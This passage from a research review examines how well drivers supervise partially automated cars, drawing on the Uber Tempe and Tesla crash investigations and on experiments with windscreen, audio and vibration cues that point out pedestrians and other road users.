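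The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

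The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. Video from inside the car showed that she looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to counter complacency.

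The evidence about attention is unusually good because a camera was filming the operator. At about 44 mph, the car covered roughly 110 m in the 5.6 seconds after it first detected Herzberg, while braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in less than 30 m. The case shows that a supervisor can miss a pedestrian on a collision path by not looking at the road. It provides little evidence about dense traffic, since the operator did not lose track of Herzberg among other road users.

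### Crossing trucks

In two fatal crashes in Florida, near Williston in 2016 and in Delray Beach in 2019, a Tesla driving on Autopilot hit the side of a truck that was crossing the highway. In both cases, the NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for inattention due to overreliance on automation. In the Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

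A truck across the road in daylight is about as visible as a road user can be, so visual crowding probably doesn't explain the crash. But the evidence of inattention is weaker than in Tempe, because the car measured force on the steering wheel, which does not show where the driver was looking. On the Swedish test track, more than a quarter of supervising drivers hit an object although almost all of them were watching the road. An investigator with only a record of steering and braking could easily have concluded that the drivers who crashed were looking elsewhere, because a driver who waits too long for the car to brake can leave the same record as one who is reading a message.

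The US regulator NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It identified 467 that fitted one of several patterns. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much freedom it allowed them.

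These figures show that supervision can fail even when there is enough time, but they do not show how many drivers saw the hazard. They also come from a review of crashes, which excludes every case in which the driver stepped in successfully, so we would expect most of the drivers in it to have failed.

NHTSA opened a later investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Another, opened in October 2025, concerns Teslas that ran red lights and was still under way when Osmonbekov described it in 2026. The interpretation of such cases depends partly on whether drivers had time to intervene, because a driver cannot be expected to correct an error that leaves no time to react.

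### What crash records leave out

NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. This programme, the Standing General Order, collects real-world crash reports (Fernandez-Matellan, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026, *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*), but not matching records of every time a driver noticed a cyclist and braked. Such corrections are evidently common. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, many regular users of three Level 2 systems said they had needed to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected.

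Crash counts also need to be divided by the amount of supervised driving in each kind of traffic, because the same counts can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a fleet of automated cars had 20 crashes in dense traffic and 10 in light traffic. If people supervised the cars for 1 million hours in dense traffic and 4 million in light traffic, the crash rate was eight times as high in dense traffic. If those hours were reversed, the rate was twice as high in light traffic.

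In the Dutch study of everyday driving, use of automation varied with road type and speed. Drivers used automated steering and speed control for 63% of their motorway time in the Tesla and 70% in the BMW, but for only 49% when travelling at 60 to 70 km/h, a speed that often means congestion. On roads with limits below 70 km/h, they used automation less than 8% of the time. These percentages cannot be used to estimate the missing hours of automation use in today's cars, because they come from a handful of drivers and Tesla's newer system is designed for city streets.

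Drivers can also avoid a difficult situation by taking over before it develops. In Stapel's workload experiment, newcomers had Autopilot off for 9.8% of their automated drive on the busy ring road and 1.9% on the straight road, compared with 5.2% and 0.7% for experienced users. If drivers generally switch automation off when traffic looks difficult, crash records for supervised driving will contain relatively few difficult situations. Dense traffic could then appear safer under automation than it would be if drivers left the system on.

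Even an accurate crash rate would not show how well drivers supervise, because it also depends on how often the car makes mistakes. If every uncorrected mistake leads to a crash, then:

crashes per hour = dangerous mistakes per hour × share of mistakes the driver fails to correct

Suppose that in dense traffic the car makes a dangerous mistake every 10 hours and the driver fails to correct one in 10,000, while in light traffic the car makes one every 100 hours and the driver fails to correct one in 1,000. Both conditions would produce one crash per 100,000 hours, even though drivers miss ten times as large a share of the mistakes in light traffic. After a software update, the crash rate could likewise fall because the car has improved, even if its drivers have become less attentive.

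Comparing crashes under automation with those in manual driving raises the same difficulty, since people choose where to use automation. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* quotes Harkey as saying there is "little evidence" that partial automation makes driving safer. His statement covers the combined performance of car and driver, so it doesn't show how often drivers overlook a pedestrian the car has also missed.

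Carmakers could fill much of this gap by recording every takeover together with the driver's gaze, the road users nearby and the car's planned path. They would also need to record the hours driven with few and with many road users in view. Some takeovers would be unnecessary because the car was about to brake anyway. Rerunning the software from just before each takeover could help separate these from necessary ones, although any simulated pedestrians would have to respond realistically to a car that kept going.

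## Whether pointing out road users helps drivers

A car that detects a cyclist can alert the driver by drawing a box around the cyclist on the windscreen, playing a sound on the cyclist's side or vibrating against the driver's back. But a driver who turns to look at a cyclist on the left is not watching a pedestrian on the right, and graphics on the windscreen can cover whatever is behind them. Heavier traffic makes the problem worse because the car has more road users to point out and the driver has no extra time to look at them.

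### Choosing whom to mark

The simplest display marks everyone the car detects, so on a busy street it mostly marks people who will never be in the way. A display that marks only hazards needs software that predicts whose path will cross the car's. The most selective display also tracks the driver's gaze and marks only the road users the driver seems to have missed.

Stapel and colleagues estimated how many alerts a gaze-based system would give, using their recordings of 91 manually driven left turns in Delft. They assumed the car would alert the driver to any road user who never came within 10° of the driver's gaze. This applied to 165 road users (1.8 per intersection), of whom only 32 (0.35 per intersection) were relevant to the turn. The table also gives the figures for marking road users regardless of gaze.

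| Whom the car would mark | Alerts per intersection | Alerts about someone the driver later recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| Everyone relevant | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Everyone more than 10° from the driver's gaze throughout | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| Only the relevant people among them | 0.35 | 0.07 |

Limiting the gaze-based alerts to relevant road users therefore cuts them from nearly two per intersection to about one every three intersections. The reduction would be larger in heavy traffic. With twice as many irrelevant road users, and drivers looking towards the same share of them, the car would have given 3.3 alerts per intersection without the relevance filter and still 0.35 with it.

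The lower figure would be hard to achieve in a real car because a researcher judged relevance after each turn, knowing how it had gone. If software wrongly classed one in ten of the 133 irrelevant people as relevant, it would add about 13 false alerts to the 32 correct ones. The gaze data also cover the whole time the car tracked each road user, but a useful alert has to come earlier, when the driver may be about to look anyway. A real system would therefore have to give more alerts or give them late.

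The filter also excludes road users the driver has looked towards without noticing, like the motorcycles described earlier, which drivers looked at but failed to report. In Delft, 321 of the 353 relevant road users came within 10° of the driver's gaze, and the system would not have pointed out any of those 321.

### What happens to people without a mark

Researchers can test whether marking some road users draws attention away from the rest by leaving some unmarked. Wang, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Inattentional Blindness in Augmented Reality Head-Up Display-Assisted Driving*, showed 60 people driving videos with added graphics and asked them to respond to critical events. Each of three groups saw a different type of graphics. The researchers analysed only the responses to pedestrians crossing the road. The graphics made people less likely to miss marked pedestrians but more likely to miss unmarked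 ones.

In a second experiment, 20 people watched videos with a high or low workload, and none of the pedestrians were marked. People missed more pedestrians when the workload was high. Wang, Wu and Chen conclude that a high workload worsens the harmful effect of the graphics. But all the videos contained graphics, and people may miss more pedestrians under a high workload even without them.

The position of the graphics also affects which hazards people miss. Chen, Song and Wang (2023), in *Inattentional blindness to unexpected hazard in augmented reality head-up display assisted driving*, showed 30 people a video in which unmarked pedestrians and motorcycles appeared unexpectedly. When the graphics were towards the edge of the view, people missed more of the hazards that briefly overlapped the graphics. When the graphics were in the centre, people missed more of the hazards outside them.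 Designers therefore cannot protect unmarked road users simply by keeping graphics clear of them.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* describes two experiments in which people viewed scenes with only selected types of object coloured in. They often perceived hazards as well as they did in a realistic view, and sometimes better. The researchers had remote operators of automated vehicles in mind, who watch the road on a screen.

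### Reading text on a real road

*Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* tested 24 people, with an average age of 23, in a real car on a closed road. They drove manually at 35 mph, 150 m behind another car, with no other traffic. The display showed text messages, which the drivers read aloud, but did not mark any road users.

Meanwhile, the drivers had to call out whenever they saw the upper brake light of the car ahead, a child-sized mannequin at the roadside or a small grey wooden square in the same position. Each driver had 24 chances to spot one of these, making 576 across all drivers. They missed 42 and responded late to another 18.

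| Text on the display | Missed or late, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| None | 5 (3%) |
| One line | 14 (10%) |
| Two lines | 19 (13%) |
| Three lines | 22 (15%) |

The published figures imply that drivers missed or responded late to 35 of 192 brake lights, about 23 of 192 wooden squares and about two of 192 mannequins. They never missed a mannequin completely. The eye tracker had usable data for 38 of the 42 complete misses and recorded the driver looking at the object in 33 of them. The object was the brake light in 29 of those 33 cases.

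The brake light may have been hard to notice because it stayed on for only about two seconds. Drivers took 2.4 seconds on average to read a one-line message and 7.3 seconds to read three lines, so the light could turn on and off while they were reading. The roadside objects, by contrast, stayed in view until the car passed them. The text also overlapped the car ahead, which appeared less than 1° wide at 150 m, so a driver who seemed to be looking at the brake light may have been reading the text in front of it.

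Because the messages had nothing to do with the road, the experiment cannot show what drawbacks boxes around pedestrians would have. The paper cites two earlier studies in which boxes around hazards made drivers less likely to overlook them. The drivers in the experiment also knew what to look for, and *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention* warns that laboratory tests may underestimate the problem for this reason. Participants in that study had to report after every trial whether a shape had appeared, which probably made them more alert to it than drivers would be to a sudden threat.

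### Marking pedestrians who might step out

*Visionary Co-Driver* (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combined prediction with gaze tracking. The system flags pedestrians at the roadside who might step out, although their current paths do not cross the car's. Software describes the scene in words, and GPT-3.5, a large language model, identifies the risky pedestrians from that description. The display puts yellow corners around them and an arc at the edge of the view, pointing towards them. Once the driver looks at a pedestrian, the corners shrink to a small triangle and the arc disappears. Pedestrians who are close together share one set of corners, which limits the number of marks in a crowd.

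The researchers recruited 41 drivers and analysed data from 36, because the eye tracker had malfunctioned for the others. These drivers had an average age of 22 and less than two years' driving experience. They sat in a mock cockpit and watched recorded daytime drives, five with each of three displays. They took a freeze-probe test on each drive.

Participants answered 55% of the questions about pedestrians correctly when the display showed only speed, time and directions, 60% when it also marked threatening vehicles, and 67% with the full system. The differences were statistically significant (p = 0.01). However, participants also scored higher on pedestrians when the display marked only vehicles, which suggests that part of the 12-point gain between the basic display and the full system may be due to chance.

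Scores for vehicles did not change significantly, although both of the more advanced displays marked threatening vehicles. Scores for other, unmarked parts of the scene were 62% with the basic display and 60% with the full system, also not a significant difference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the system does not harm awareness of other things. But they did not report separate results for marked and unmarked pedestrians, and Wang, Wu and Chen had found harm to drivers' awareness of unmarked pedestrians.

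The paper says that the displays did not significantly affect workload, but its reported p-value of 0.02 is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Participants rated their workload lowest with the vehicle marks (6.1), and about equally high with the basic display (10.2) and the full system, which also marked pedestrians (9.9). The pedestrian marks may have cancelled out a benefit of the vehicle marks.

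The system is also far from ready for the road. Its detector found only 57.5% of the pedestrians in a set of street videos, although many of those it missed were far away. The first version took nearly 17 seconds to process two seconds of video. The researchers estimate that newer components could reduce this to 2.3 seconds, but a pedestrian can walk about 3 m in that time, roughly the width of a lane.

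Xiang and colleagues expect that beyond some number, extra prompts would burden drivers more than help them. They did not look for this limit or compare light with dense traffic. Gao and colleagues compared the two traffic levels, but their experiment was too small to show whether dense traffic changed the overall effect of the boxes.

### Directions by ear

A sound cannot block a driver's view of a pedestrian, and the driver can hear it while looking elsewhere. Arabian and colleagues tested spoken warnings with 48 drivers aged 24 to 69, who supervised a simulated Level 2 car at 60 mph with their hands on the wheel. After four seconds of driving, all the screens went grey for at least four seconds. When the road reappeared, the automation was off, a stationary car was three seconds ahead and a truck blocked one of the neighbouring lanes.

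A recorded voice spoke one word through headphones, either as the road reappeared or up to 0.6 seconds earlier. "Left" or "right" indicated the free lane in one drive and the truck's position in the other. In some trials of both drives, the voice said "look" instead.

| Warning | Time to first steering movement | First movement in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the free lane | 0.51 s | 94% |
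| Direction of the truck | 0.55 s | 95% |
| "Look" | 0.93 s | 86% |

Naming the free lane saved drivers about 0.4 seconds compared with saying "look", and the car travels 11 m in that time. But the experiment measured steering, and drivers could have steered correctly without noticing the truck. Because the directional warnings were always right and the word lasted only 0.4 seconds, drivers who heard it 0.6 seconds early could choose a direction before they saw the road. Arabian and colleagues also describe an earlier video experiment by de Winter and colleagues, in which sounds sped up responses but people looked mainly at obstacles and mirrors, whatever the sound.

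With only two other vehicles on the road, drivers needed just one word to know what to do. At a busy junction, a cyclist could be on the left and a pedestrian on the right, and a driver warned about one might steer towards the other.

### Directions by touch

In Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, 18 students and research staff monitored a simulated automated car through four camera views, without having to control it. Eight other vehicles stood around the car, about 50 m away, and up to three of them then drove towards it at almost the same time. In some trials, participants had both the screens and a vest that vibrated on their back to indicate the direction of each approaching vehicle. In others, they had only the screens or only the vest.

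Participants rated their own awareness after each trial. The score adds their ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts their ratings of how demanding the situation was. The average score was 21.28 with the screens alone, 23.69 with the vest alone and 25.45 with both.

People rated their awareness higher with dark screens and a vest than with a view of the street. The vest gave them no information about stationary vehicles, but it signalled how many vehicles were approaching, from where and in what order, which was exactly what they had to report in each trial. The paper does not give the accuracy of those reports, so the ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

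Wang and colleagues always used eight vehicles, which they describe as simulating dense urban traffic, so they did not compare lighter and heavier traffic. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher when they monitored a drone surrounded by 14 others than when they monitored the car. This difference may not be due only to the number of objects, because the drones were also at three different heights and the vest used a more complicated code for them.

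*Buzz Buzz* (2026) tested the effect of vibrations with freeze-probe questions instead of self-ratings. People played the game Fruit Ninja while a simulated car drove itself, and vibrations indicated the kind of event ahead, such as an animal on the road or a traffic jam, but not where each road user was. The vibrations helped people identify every type of situation except roadworks. Their effect on answers to more detailed questions was less consistent, but some conditions had fewer than ten answers to a question, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. Because the participants were playing a game rather than supervising the car, they may also have gained more from the vibrations than someone already watching the road would.

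### Road users the car has not detected

With any of these cues, a car can only point out what it has detected. If it has missed a cyclist, it cannot draw a box around them, yet this is when the driver's help matters most. The experiments with sounds and the vest avoided this problem because the simulator tracked the position of every vehicle.

A display that marks the pedestrians a car detects could improve the driver's awareness overall but make it more dangerous when the car fails to detect someone. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians cross the car's path and the car detects 990 of them. Without marks, the driver notices 90% of all pedestrians, whether or not the car detects them. If marks raise that share to 95% for the 990 but lower it to 80% for the other ten, the driver notices about 949 pedestrians instead of 900. But the number that both the car and the driver miss doubles from one to two.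 These percentages are invented, but Wang, Wu and Chen found changes in the same directions.

Marks could still help with other errors, such as when a car detects a pedestrian but wrongly predicts that they will wait at the kerb. A car that marks everyone it detects would mark that pedestrian for the driver. Marking only predicted hazards keeps the number of alerts low in dense traffic, but the wrong prediction that keeps the car from braking would then also keep it from marking the pedestrian.

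Another possible advantage of marking everyone is that a missing box would mean the car had not detected someone. With a selective display, it could also mean that the car had classified the person as harmless or that the driver had already looked at them. But the driver would have to notice one person without a box in a street full of boxes, and the video experiments suggest that people are more likely to overlook such a person.

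Some systems could also mark objects that the car has detected but cannot identify. In *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025) propose a display that would use visual cues and sounds to guide the driver's gaze step by step from its current position to an unidentified hazard. The display would need separate software to locate the hazard first, and the researchers have not yet built a prototype or tested it with drivers.

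Such a system might have helped in Tempe, where Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg but never recognised her as a pedestrian. A mark on the windscreen alone would probably have done little, because the operator was looking down, but a sound could have got her attention. Neither alert would help if the sensors missed a pedestrian altogether. The car would then need a second detection system that tends to fail in different situations from the first.

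Displays may also affect how much drivers trust the car. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) studied displays that show what a highly automated car has detected, what it predicts and what it plans to do. People who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities, though overall the results suggested that people trusted automated cars too much. A convincing display may raise people's opinion of the car if a poor one can lower it. A supervising driver who sees accurate boxes around nearly everyone may then expect the car to brake even for a person who has no box.
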